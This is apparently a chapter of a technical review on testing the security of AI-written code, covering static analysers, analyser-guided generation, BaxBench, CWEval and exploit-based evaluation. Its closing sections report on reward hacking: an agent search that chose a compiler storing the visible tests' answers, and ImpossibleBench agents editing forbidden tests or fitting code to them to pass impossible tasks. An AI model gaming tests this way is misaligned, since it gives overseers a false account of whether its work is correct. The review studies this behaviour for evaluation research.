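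### Three analysers and one security instruction

The choice of analyser can also change a study's conclusions, such as whether asking for secure code works. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) tested ten models on 84 programming tasks in C and C++, once with each model described as a "helpful assistant" and once with it described as good at writing secure code. Most of the models were small, and all, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old.

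The table shows how many weakness classes each analyser found across all ten models. The last two columns show the share of code files with at least one warning, calculated from the paper's counts for each model.

| Analyser | Classes, ordinary | Classes, secure | Files flagged, ordinary | Files flagged, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 37 | 29 | 22% | 22% |
| Snyk Code | 10 | 12 | – | – |
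| CodeShield | 3 | 2 | 4% | 5% |

The paper's file counts for Snyk Code are identical to CodeQL's, evidently by mistake, so the table leaves them out.

CodeQL found fewer classes of vulnerability after the security instruction, and Snyk Code found more. Shahid and colleagues read the CodeQL result as a reduction in vulnerabilities and the Snyk Code result as a slight increase. Neither conclusion is reliable, because a class counts once however many files it appears in. The share of files that CodeQL flagged didn't change. Some of the drop in classes came from missing code. With the security instruction, Llama 2 wrote code for 62 of the 84 tasks, down from 83, and its number of classes fell from 11 to 2. CodeQL also couldn't check files that didn't compile.

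No weakness class appeared in the results of all three analysers. This is partly because their coverage differs, since CodeShield had only 23 rules for these languages, and partly because they label weaknesses differently. For example, writing past the end of a block of memory has several CWE numbers, and the analysers don't always use the same one. CodeQL can also attach several numbers to one warning. Its counts for four classes related to file paths match one another for every model, so they are probably the same warnings counted four times.

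### Flaws that no general rule describes

A familiar flaw can take a form that its rule doesn't cover. This can happen by accident, as in the redirect program, or on purpose, because CodeQL's queries and CodeShield's rules are public and an attacker can find out what they cover. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the code comes from someone who wants a flaw to get through.

Other flaws have no suspicious form at all. This function shows a customer an invoice:

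```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def invoice(number):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = %s", (number,))
    return render(cursor.fetchone())
```

Any logged-in customer can read other customers' invoices by changing the number in the address, because the code doesn't check who an invoice belongs to. An analyser that traces data into dangerous calls has nothing to report, since the query is parameterised and the invoice number must be an integer. The same code could be correct if the page were for the company's accountants, who may see every invoice.

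Business logic errors are similar. A shop that accepts an order for minus three items may pay the customer, and one that fails to cancel a used voucher may give the same discount twice. The arithmetic and database calls are ordinary. The flaw is that the program does something other than what the business intended, and that intention may not appear anywhere in the code.

Developers can write a rule for their own project, for example that every function that reads an invoice must first call a function that checks the owner. This works only if they have already decided who may see what and the rule covers every route to the data. The AI review in GitHub's checks isn't limited to fixed rules, so it could detect a missing ownership check, but GitHub's announcements give no figures on how often it does.

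## Giving the analyser's warnings to the model as it writes

GitHub's agent gets an analyser's warnings only after it has written the code. In November 2026, Daniele Lunghi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg and three other universities tested giving a model the warnings while it was still writing. Their study, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, compares this with older repair loops and checks the same programs for both function and security.

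### Rolling back the flagged line

The study introduces two strategies, called Comment and Steering. In both, a controlling program runs Semgrep each time the model completes a line. If Semgrep raises a warning, the program stops the model, deletes the flagged code and adds the warning to the text the model continues from. Neither strategy needs access to the model's weights.

With Comment, the model has to announce each block of code in a comment before writing it. After a warning, the controlling program deletes everything back to the latest announcement and inserts a second comment with Semgrep's message. Suppose a model loads a product list with Python's standard XML parser, which a malicious file can cause to use up the computer's memory. After the rollback, the code might continue like this:

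```python
# We will now load the product list.
# I will avoid this issue: the standard XML parser is open to attack
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET
```

Steering instead puts the warning and a recommended fix at the end of the user's request, with an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same warning comes back in the next round, the controlling program deletes the whole answer, because an early choice such as an imported package may be the cause. After at most five rollbacks, the model finishes the program with Semgrep switched off.

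GPT-5.2 wrote the recommendations, one for each Semgrep rule, before the experiments. Steering therefore adds another model's advice to the analyser's warning, while Comment supplies only the warning.

### Repair loops and a control without an analyser

*Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) introduced Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP), the main repair loop in the comparison. The model writes a complete program and Bandit checks it. The model then turns Bandit's report into several possible fixes and tries each one repeatedly until Bandit reports no issues.

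In the original test, GPT-4 wrote programs for 470 tasks, and FDSP cut the share that Bandit flagged from 40.2% to 7.4%. When GPT-4 criticised and corrected its own code without Bandit's report, the share fell only to 24.8%. CodeQL, which was not used to guide the repairs, flagged 7.7% of the programs after FDSP and 8.7% after self-correction, so most of FDSP's advantage appeared only in Bandit's results. Alrashedy and colleagues acknowledged that the repairs could break programs but ran no functional tests.

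Lunghi and colleagues tested FDSP with Bandit and with Semgrep. They also included PromSec, which broke many working programs in the Utah re-test.

Their control was Self-Refine, which uses no analyser. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, then criticise and revise it up to four times. This improved results on most of the seven kinds of task they tried, but hardly helped with mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its answers was that everything looked good. If Self-Refine does as well as a loop with an analyser, the benefit may come from a second look at the code rather than from the warnings.

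### Three models, three benchmarks and a disputed judge

The study used two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the newer and larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. All the tasks were in Python. SecEvalPlus, the part of CodeSecEval used here, has 140 tasks whose solutions rarely trigger a warning. In BaxBench, models write web applications, which are then attacked while they run. The study used 84 of its tasks.

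The third benchmark, RiskyPy, suits analysers by design (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026). A language model combines up to three risky kinds of programming, such as reading XML and running system commands, into a task that doesn't mention security. The task stays in the benchmark only if a small model can solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flags a second model's solution. The published version has 101 tasks, and Lunghi and colleagues used 73. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote the published tasks, which may make them easier for that model than for the others.

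SecEvalPlus and BaxBench have their own security tests, but RiskyPy has none. Bandit and Semgrep were used to select its tasks and guide the models, so scoring the programs with them would be circular. Instead, GPT-5.1 judged whether the programs worked and whether they were secure. To check its security verdicts, two experienced engineers labelled 50 programs. They agreed on only 33 (66%), with one judging 30 programs secure and the other 17. GPT-5.1's verdicts matched the first engineer's on 37 programs and the second's on 36. On the 33 programs where the engineers agreed, its verdict matched theirs on 28.

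The share of RiskyPy programs counted as secure therefore depends heavily on how strict the judge is, though this matters less when comparing strategies. The functionality scores have a similar weakness. When Chenail-Larcher and colleagues asked three reviewers whether 30 programs worked, one rejected three and another rejected 24. GPT-5.1 matched the majority on 26 of the 29 programs that had a majority verdict, but because those two reviewers disagreed so often, the third largely decided that verdict.

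### How much there was to repair

Guidance can help a model fix only the flaws that the analyser reports. On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the functional programs failed a security test, and Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs (five out of 89, for the smaller Qwen model). A model that fixed every flagged flaw would still leave more than 94% of the insecure programs unchanged. The share that guidance could fix may be a little higher, because CodeSecEval's tests can also fail good code.

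DeepSeek's joint rate on SecEvalPlus rose from 31.4% to 34.8% with Steering, a gain of 14 programs over three runs that was not statistically significant. The analysers had flagged only nine of DeepSeek's functional but insecure programs, so the warnings can't account for the whole rise. Differences of a few points in this study can evidently arise by chance.

On BaxBench, the analysers flagged about a third of DeepSeek's working applications that could be exploited. Flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable than working applications overall, with exploits succeeding against 39% and 41% respectively. On RiskyPy, the analysers caught most of the insecure programs, but mainly because they flagged 90% of DeepSeek's working programs. GPT-5.1 judged about half of those secure.

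### The best case

The table shows DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy, the most favourable combination in the study. The first three columns are percentages. The last two show output tokens and running time as multiples of the figures for the model without guidance, which wrote 445 tokens per program in two seconds.

| Strategy | Functional | Secure | Joint rate | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
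| No guidance | 96.3 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment | 81.3 | 60.3 | 45.7 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Steering | 82.2 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7 | 88.6 | 61.6 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| PromSec | 77.6 | 59.4 | 44.7 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 18.3 | 18.0 |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 11.9 points, or about nine tasks per run. The share of secure programs rose by 23.3 points, but nearly half of that rise came from programs that didn't work. The share of working programs fell by 14 points.

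The gains for Steering, FDSP with Bandit and Self-Refine were statistically significant. However, the test treats the three runs as independent even though they repeat the same 73 tasks, so it probably overstates the certainty of the results.

Self-Refine, which doesn't use an analyser, came within a point of Steering, a difference of two programs out of 219 over all three runs. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't require static analysis, as Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge. Comment lowered the joint rate, which suggests that Steering's recommended fixes may have mattered more than Semgrep's messages. The researchers didn't try giving the model security advice at the start without running an analyser, which would have helped to separate the two.

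Steering's clearest advantage is that it uses few output tokens. Across all models and benchmarks, Comment and Steering used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as the unguided model, because they usually rewrite only part of a program. In the best case, Steering used less than a fifth as many as FDSP with Bandit. But it took slightly longer, about 19 seconds per program compared with 16, because the controlling program had to run Semgrep after every line and restart the model after every warning. With a fast model, those delays can exceed the time saved by generating fewer tokens.

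### Models that could not make the repair

No strategy significantly improved either Qwen model's joint rate on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering made more of their code secure but broke enough programs that their joint rates fell. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the share of secure programs rose from 42.0% to 56.6%, but functionality fell from 82.6% to 62.6% and the joint rate fell from 34.7% to 30.6%. The smaller model's joint rate fell from 31.5% to 28.8%.

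Lunghi and colleagues examined the results for each kind of warning. One rule flags `eval`, a function that runs a piece of text as Python code. Replacing it often means writing new code to interpret the text. After this warning, DeepSeek fixed 21 of 33 cases and broke none. The larger Qwen model fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23, and the smaller one fixed none of 19 and broke 6.

Fixing the XML warning only requires changing the parser. DeepSeek fixed 30 of 99 cases and broke two, while the larger Qwen model fixed nine of 99 and broke six. The smaller Qwen model fixed none of 33 and broke two. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that guidance helps most with warnings that have such local fixes. This may hold for weaker models, although a margin of three cases is weak evidence. It doesn't hold for DeepSeek, which did best on the harder `eval` warning.

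These counts also understate the harm guidance did. If the unguided program was already secure, the study labels the case "did nothing", even when guidance stopped the program from working. With Steering, DeepSeek produced about 80 fewer working programs across the three benchmarks, but the study counts only 32 as broken across all rules. The paper calls its breakage rate an upper limit, but given this labelling, the rate is probably too low.

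### Following a warning against the task

On BaxBench, Steering reduced DeepSeek's joint rate from 38.9% to 28.6%, mainly because of one Semgrep rule about the network address a web server listens on. BaxBench requires 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from other machines. Semgrep flags this address because a programmer may use it by accident and expose a private test server. A model that follows the warning typically chooses an address that accepts connections only from the same machine. Each application runs in its own container, so nothing outside the container can then reach it.

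In 83 cases, Semgrep raised this warning on a task where the unguided application worked. The models removed the required address in 79 of them, despite a prompt to put the task first. DeepSeek's functionality fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share of exploitable applications also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but mainly because the exploits couldn't reach the broken ones. About 60% of working applications were secure with or without Steering.

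Lunghi and colleagues call this behaviour overcompliance. The experiment's design encouraged it, though, because a model that correctly kept 0.0.0.0 triggered the same warning and another rollback. Models could still keep code after a warning. RiskyPy tasks often require a program to fetch a web address chosen while it runs, and when Semgrep flagged this, DeepSeek kept the code in 53% of cases.

FDSP with Bandit did even worse on BaxBench. Only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications worked afterwards, and none of the Qwen models' did. Lunghi and colleagues attribute the failures to changes in the server's address. But they also report that Bandit had flagged fewer than 1% of DeepSeek's original applications, so the loop should have had almost nothing to repair. Bandit may have run with broader settings in the loop than in that count.

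Models don't always accept a wrong warning. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions and gave them analysis notes, some of them false. A false note that a safety check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. But when a note falsely described a missing check as present, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 points.

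The two results are compatible. A model can disprove a claim about a missing check by reading the function. Semgrep's warning about 0.0.0.0 accurately described the code and was wrong only because of what the task required. The tasks also differed, since the models in Liu and Gao's study only had to give a verdict, while those in Lunghi's had to write new code after a rollback.

A possible remedy is to check each warning before acting on it. Lunghi and colleagues suggest removing warnings that conflict with the task, or requiring the model either to fix the code or to justify it from the specification. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) similarly classifies each warning as true or false, then fixes or suppresses it. In Liu and Gao's study, checking every note in a separate request and showing the model which ones were wrong recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model and about half as much for a second,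 though the second gain was not statistically significant. Instructions to be more sceptical didn't reliably help, which fits the failure of Steering's instruction to put the task first.

### Scoring code with the analyser that guided it

Lunghi and colleagues also measured how much guidance appears to help when the analysers score the results. For each strategy on RiskyPy, the table shows two changes in percentage points. The first is in the share of programs that work and that neither analyser flags. The second is in the share that work and that GPT-5.1 classifies as secure.

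| Strategy | Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +12.3 / −6.8 | +28.8 / +0.5 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +47.0 / +11.9 | +25.1 / −4.1 |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 | +27.9 / −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +48.4 / +9.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 |

All 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement by the analysers' count, with an average gain of about 30 points. Only two, both for DeepSeek, showed a significant improvement by GPT-5.1's verdicts, and the average gain was less than half a point. Seven of the 12 joint rates fell.

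GPT-5.1's unreliability can't explain a gap of this size. Random errors in its verdicts would make a real gain look smaller, but even if the measured gain were only half the real one, the real average gain would be less than one point.

False alarms are a better explanation. GPT-5.1 judged that between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs were already secure. If a model rewrites one of these so that the warning disappears, the analyser's score improves but the program is no safer. Other programs remained insecure after the warning disappeared.

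The same problem affects an experiment in the RiskyPy paper, in which Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had two small models repair their own programs whenever Bandit raised a warning. The share of programs that worked and passed Bandit rose from 3.0% to 17.8% for one model and from 2.0% to 25.7% for the other, but the share that worked, whether or not they passed Bandit, roughly halved for both. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues treat Semgrep as an independent check of the security gain. But Lunghi and colleagues point out that Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns, so a change that removes a warning from one will often remove it from the other.

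Newer models show a smaller version of the same gap. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested a repair loop on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The loop gave the model up to three warnings per round and kept a revision only if it passed the tests available to the model and produced fewer warnings. For Opus 5.5, the share of programs with a security warning fell from 42.7% to 13.8%. The joint rate rose much less, from 74.9% to 79.9% on CWEval and from 58.5% to 61.5% on BaxBench.

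Kadam also tried a simpler method with the same number of requests to the model. This method generated four programs, discarded any that failed the available tests, and used the analysers' warnings to choose among the rest. With it, Opus 5.5 reached 78.2% on CWEval and 60.5% on BaxBench. For all four models, the difference between this method and the repair loop was within the margin of error on both benchmarks. An analyser's warnings may therefore be as useful for choosing between finished programs as for guiding a model's rewrites.

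## Running the code against tests and exploits: BaxBench and CWEval

Running a program reveals a flaw only if a test looks for it. This function, which lets visitors download reports, passes ordinary functional tests but fails a basic security test:

```python
FOLDER = Path("/srv/reports")

def download(name):
    return (FOLDER / name).read_bytes()
```

One functional test might save a report in the folder, request it by name and compare the contents. Another might request a report that doesn't exist and check for an error. The function passes both. But it also accepts a path to another folder in `name`, so a visitor may be able to read the server's configuration files, a vulnerability called path traversal (CWE-22).

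A security test for this flaw saves a file of random text outside the folder, sends a name that leads to it, and checks whether the text comes back. The function could return that text only by reading the forbidden file, so false alarms are very unlikely. This version passes:

```python
def download(name):
    path = (FOLDER / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(FOLDER):
        raise PermissionError("outside the reports folder")
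    return path.read_bytes()
```

A function that raised an error for every name would also pass the security test, so the same program has to be tested for both functionality and security.

### BaxBench: attacking a running application

BaxBench does this with complete web applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios, such as a login service, with 14 web frameworks in six programming languages. The model receives a description of every address the application must answer, with the expected inputs and outputs. BaxBench runs the application in an isolated container and sends it ordinary requests to test whether it works. It then runs exploits that security experts wrote for that scenario. The exploits can read the application's replies and inspect its files, database, and use of memory and processor time. Neither the tests nor the exploits depend on how the code is written, so the same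 ones work for all 14 frameworks.

When BaxBench appeared in February 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working applications for about 60% of the tasks. Across all models tested, exploits succeeded against about half of the working applications. By the end of the year, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) reported in *AutoBaxBuilder* that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote working applications for 81% of tasks, and that for 60% of tasks the application both worked and resisted the exploits. They left out exploits that exhaust a server's resources, because these often depended on limits the task never mentioned.

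The scores of newer models look surprisingly similar. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gives the published joint rate of Claude Opus 4.5 as 56.1%, and Kadam's experiments with repair loops started from 58.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, found that only 57.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's applications worked at all, although it solves 96% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in real projects. The model is unlikely to be 23 points worse than Claude 4.5 Sonnet at writing small web applications, so differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap, and we can't tell from these figures whether models have stopped improving.

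Changing an existing project securely seems harder than writing a small application. Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 such changes in June 2026, and it scored 59.8% on function and 19.0% on security. Endor Labs has since ranked Fable 5.1 first on both measures.

Von Arx and colleagues found two incorrect functional tests and two ambiguous task descriptions among BaxBench's 28 scenarios. The functional tests can also reject code that is too strict. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 each scenario in one Python framework with three prompts. The first was BaxBench's ordinary prompt. The second added requirements from a security manual that Farinha had written. The third named the weaknesses that the exploits target, which a real user wouldn't know.

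| Prompt | Functional (of 28) | Functional, and no exploit succeeded | Of these, at least one security test unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 | 17 | 3 or more |
| With security requirements | 21 | 18 | 3 or more |
| Naming the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 6 or more |

Six applications that had worked with the ordinary prompt failed when the prompt included the security requirements. Four of them were stricter than the tests allowed. One required a password of at least eight characters, but the test registers a user with a five-character password. Another did not start because the secret key BaxBench supplies was too short. Many website owners would prefer the stricter version. The differences in the joint count are too small to show that either of the other prompts is better than the ordinary one.

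The last column is calculated from Farinha's counts of applications on which every security test finished. An application counts as secure if no exploit succeeds, even if an exploit stopped before reaching the attack, which can happen when the application rejects an earlier request that the exploit depends on. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, exploits failed because the models had made their servers unreachable. A functional test catches an unreachable server, but a working application may pass that test and count as secure even though an exploit never properly attacked it.

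### CWEval: two sets of tests for one function

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of test to much smaller programs. It has 119 tasks, mostly single functions, covering five languages and 31 weakness classes. Each request describes the function precisely but doesn't mention security. For each task, the researchers wrote one secure solution, which passes every test, and at least one insecure solution, which passes the functional tests but fails a security test. The insecure solutions confirm that code for the task can work and still be insecure, and that the tests would detect this.

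Besides checking the value a function returns, the tests may set a time limit, verify that a database still holds the right data, or run C code with a tool that reports illegal memory access.

Nine models from 2024 wrote working code much more often than code that was also secure. GPT-4o scored 80.8% for function and 50.2% for function and security together (the joint rate), and the gap for the other eight ranged from 26 to 35 points. Kadam's starting joint rate for Claude Opus 5.5, 74.9%, shows how much models have improved on this test since then.

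CWEval also shows how much SafeCoder's original evaluation missed by checking security with CodeQL and testing function on separate tasks. That evaluation found a large security gain for CodeLlama-7B and little loss of function. On CWEval, SafeCoder halved the share of programs that worked, from 30.8% to 15.4%, and lowered the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among working programs, the secure share barely changed, from 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code, which general coding tests rarely require.

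The analysers' verdicts were also unstable. CyberSecEval started from 1,916 pieces of code that its analyser had flagged. When Peng and colleagues reran the analyser on the benchmark's extracts, it flagged only 562, because many extracts were incomplete or lacked dependencies.

They also examined a CodeQL rule for programs that should redirect visitors only within one website. The rule flags a program that merely checks whether the site's domain name appears somewhere in the address, but it misses the same check if the programmer first stores the domain name in a variable.

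The paper presents a program as secure to show that CodeQL also gives false alarms, but CodeQL is right to flag it. The program checks only the last letters of the domain, so it would also accept a different domain that ends in the same letters. Even security researchers can misread a program of a few lines, but CWEval's own security tests for this task include such an address and would have caught the mistake.

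### Clean scans and successful exploits

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo's *Beyond Static Guarantees* (September 2026) measured how often Python code that passes static analysis can still be exploited. The study began with 1,355 files from three collections: 810 from RedCode, which test how AI agents handle risky code; 424 from CyberNative, which a language model had written to be vulnerable; and 121 from SecurityEval, which are based on programming tasks. Bandit or Semgrep flagged 701 of the files, and the other 654 passed both.

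An AI agent then read the clean files and proposed 394 possible flaws in 235 of them. Another agent wrote attacks and ran them in a sandbox, with five separate runs for each flaw. A flaw counted as confirmed if at least three runs demonstrated its effect, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder. The agents confirmed 120 flaws in 83 files, or 12.7% of those that had passed both analysers.

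The study counted only security flaws. It ran no functional tests and counted a crash only if crashing was itself the weakness. Many of the flaws may matter little, though. Twenty-seven of the 120 involve excessive use of memory or processor time, and another 29 involve weak random numbers, which are harmless in a dice game but serious in a password reset link.

The agents confirmed all 29 proposed cases of weak random numbers. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that demonstrating this flaw may only require showing that the program uses an ordinary random number generator. They also note that both agents used the same small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so one agent may have repeated the other's mistakes. By the paper's counts, there were five runs for each of 394 flaws, or 1,970 runs in total, but the agents executed code in the sandbox only 1,304 times. If that count covers all five runs for each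 flaw, the agents executed no code in at least a third of the runs.

The 12.7% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary AI-written code. RedCode supplied 88% of the confirmed flaws, while the agents confirmed only two of the 37 flaws they proposed in SecurityEval. Pourleyli and colleagues call their rate a lower bound, because the agents never attacked files in which they suspected no flaws and the sandbox blocked some attacks. This holds if every confirmation was correct, but no person checked them.

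The analysers took 77 seconds for all the files. The agents took almost 29 hours and used 96 million tokens, or about 1.2 million for each file with a confirmed flaw. Pourleyli and colleagues recommend saving this kind of testing for selected code.

### Acting on the results

So far the tests have only measured security. They become a defence when someone uses the results to reject a program, repair it or train the model. CWEval's published scores can show what rejection would achieve, although Peng and colleagues present them only as measurements. For each task, a model writes *n* programs, of which *c* are functional and secure. The benchmark then calculates

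$$\text{func-sec@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that none of *k* programs drawn from the *n* passes every test. With *k* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary joint rate. With *k* = 10, it gives the joint rate for someone who generates ten programs, runs all the tests on each, and keeps one that passes. The table gives results in per cent, based on 100 programs per task.

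| Model | Joint rate, one program | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | At least one of 50 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.2 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5 | 60.3 | 67.7 | 95.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 94.7 |

Generating ten programs instead of one takes ten times as much computation and adds between 12 and 16 points. With ten attempts, GPT-4o mini scores higher than the larger GPT-4o does with one. Another 40 programs add only 4 to 7 points. For about 23% of tasks, 50 attempts by GPT-4o include a program that works but none that is also secure. Rejecting insecure programs then leaves no working program, so either the model needs more information or a program needs repair.

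These are best-case figures, because the same tests are used to choose the program and to score it. They don't show how well the chosen programs would resist other attacks. Whoever wrote the tests also knew which weakness each task was meant to provoke, which a developer usually doesn't know.

Test results can also be used in training, which adds no overhead when people later use the model. Le and colleagues did this successfully by rewarding models according to how their code fared against real attacks in a sandbox. *SecureVibe* applies the idea to a coding agent built on Qwen 3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model. The researchers first fine-tuned the agent on about 1,650 examples from stronger models. Some showed how to write secure code, and others how to plan for security risks or write security tests. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for passing both functional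 and security tests, 0.5 for passing only the functional tests, and a penalty for failing both.

They tested the agent on 420 tasks from AutoBaxBench, a newer collection in the style of BaxBench, which they had kept out of training. The joint rate rose from 18.5% to 32.2% after fine-tuning and to 33.9% after reinforcement learning with the test-based reward. The reinforcement learning step added only 1.7 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. On 100 tasks from real projects, it added about one successful program.

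Most of the overall gain came from an increase in the share of programs that worked, from 33.7% to 51.0%. If the secure share of working programs had stayed the same, the joint rate would still have reached about 28%. The remaining six points came from better security among working programs.

Wang and colleagues also tried a form of rejection, fine-tuning the agent only on programs that had passed both kinds of test. This raised the joint rate to 27.9% on AutoBaxBench but lowered it from 13.3% to 9.3% on the tasks from real projects. The agent evidently learned something from examples of planning and testing that it did not learn from finished secure programs. The test-based reward may have added so little because success was rare. During training, only about 15% of attempts on the real projects earned the full reward, compared with 30% on AutoBaxBench.

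### The attacks nobody wrote

A failed exploit rules out only one attack, so a measured joint rate is an upper limit on the true rate. Von Arx and colleagues measured how much this matters by having GPT-5 write new functional tests and exploits for BaxBench's 28 scenarios. They kept an exploit only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of an application and failed against a patched one.

On the same 2,227 working applications, the new exploits flagged more than twice as many as insecure as the experts' exploits had. A manual audit of all 71 new exploits found only one that was unsound, so false alarms don't explain the increase. The new exploits tried more ways of attacking the same weakness in 11 scenarios and covered additional weakness classes in six. The experts' exploits had therefore missed more than half of the applications now known to be insecure. If they also missed half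 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's insecure applications, its true joint rate would be about 39% instead of 60%.

The new exploits also have gaps. They missed 164 applications that the experts' exploits had caught, mostly because they didn't check whether an application stored passwords as plain text, so it makes sense to run both sets. Writing a complete scenario and its tests by hand takes three hours. Generating them automatically takes about two hours and costs about $4, plus 15 minutes for a person to check the result, so a developer could afford to do it for a real application.

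More tests still won't help if they all check for the same kind of flaw. Suppose a model writes 100 working versions of the report download. In 30 of them, a visitor can read files outside the folder. Another 20 keep visitors inside the folder but let any customer read any other customer's reports. The security tests try several ways to reach files outside the folder and catch 24 of the 30.

That leaves 76 programs that pass every test, and 26 of them, or 34%, are insecure. The measured joint rate is 76%, but the true rate is 50%. If the developers added path traversal tests until they caught all 30 programs with that flaw, 70 programs would pass and 20 of those, or 29%, would still be insecure. Finding the remaining 20 would require a test that logs in as one customer and requests another's report.

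## When models satisfy the tests instead of the task

The models in BaxBench and CWEval never see the tests that score them, but a coding agent at work usually runs the project's tests, reads the failures and changes the code until the tests pass. Developers also use test results to train models and to choose among finished programs. Each process favours code that passes the tests, and there may be an easier way to pass them than doing the task.

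Suppose the task is to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the tests check that 0 gives 32 and 100 gives 212. This function passes both:

```python
def to_fahrenheit(celsius):
    if celsius == 0:
        return 32
    return 212
```

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the only test checks 100 degrees. A function that always returns 212 passes the test, but it also returns 212 for 20 degrees, when the correct answer is 68. Alibaba's Qwen team calls this visible-test overfitting in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Other researchers call it reward hacking or cheating, though a model can do it without any intent to deceive.

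*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that was due in large part to the selection process. An agent repeatedly tried to write a C compiler, and a search program kept whichever version passed the most visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. The search program instead chose a version that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

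Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that when a shortcut scores well during training, later versions of the model become more likely to use it.

### Tests that contradict the task

Shortcuts are hard to count in an ordinary benchmark because a shortcut and a real solution both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests to contradict the task description. If the description implies that a function should return 2 but the altered test requires 3, only code that departs from the description can pass.

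The researchers used 103 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected result. The "conflicting" version adds a copy of an existing test with a different expected result, so the code would have to return two different results for the same input. For the bug-fixing tasks, the researchers threw out any altered tests that passed with the known correct fix or with no change to the code. They couldn't check the altered puzzle tests because they had no reference solutions for the puzzles.

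The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that an agent passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug-fixing tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50%, o3 scored 49%, and the average for all eight models was 38%. GPT-4.1 cheated very little. The models cheated far less on the puzzles under the same strict instructions, and GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 one-off versions (2.9%). All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

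The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, and in at least two-fifths of the cases where they cheated, they left the tests unchanged and fitted the code to them.

Zhong and colleagues treat every pass as unambiguous cheating, which is slightly too strong. A few agents passed without seeing the tests, apparently because their code was flexible enough to accept unexpected requirements. An agent might also follow a test in good faith, since bug reports are often vague and a test is precise. This is more plausible for the one-off tasks than for the conflicting ones. But hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero, so nearly all the passes depended on seeing them.

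### Instructions and a way to stop

The table shows how two changes affected cheating on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict instructions, and the agent can hand the task to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 54 | 9 |
| o3 | – | 49 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 | smaller drop |

Strict wording helped much more on the puzzles. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting puzzles fell from as high as 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%.

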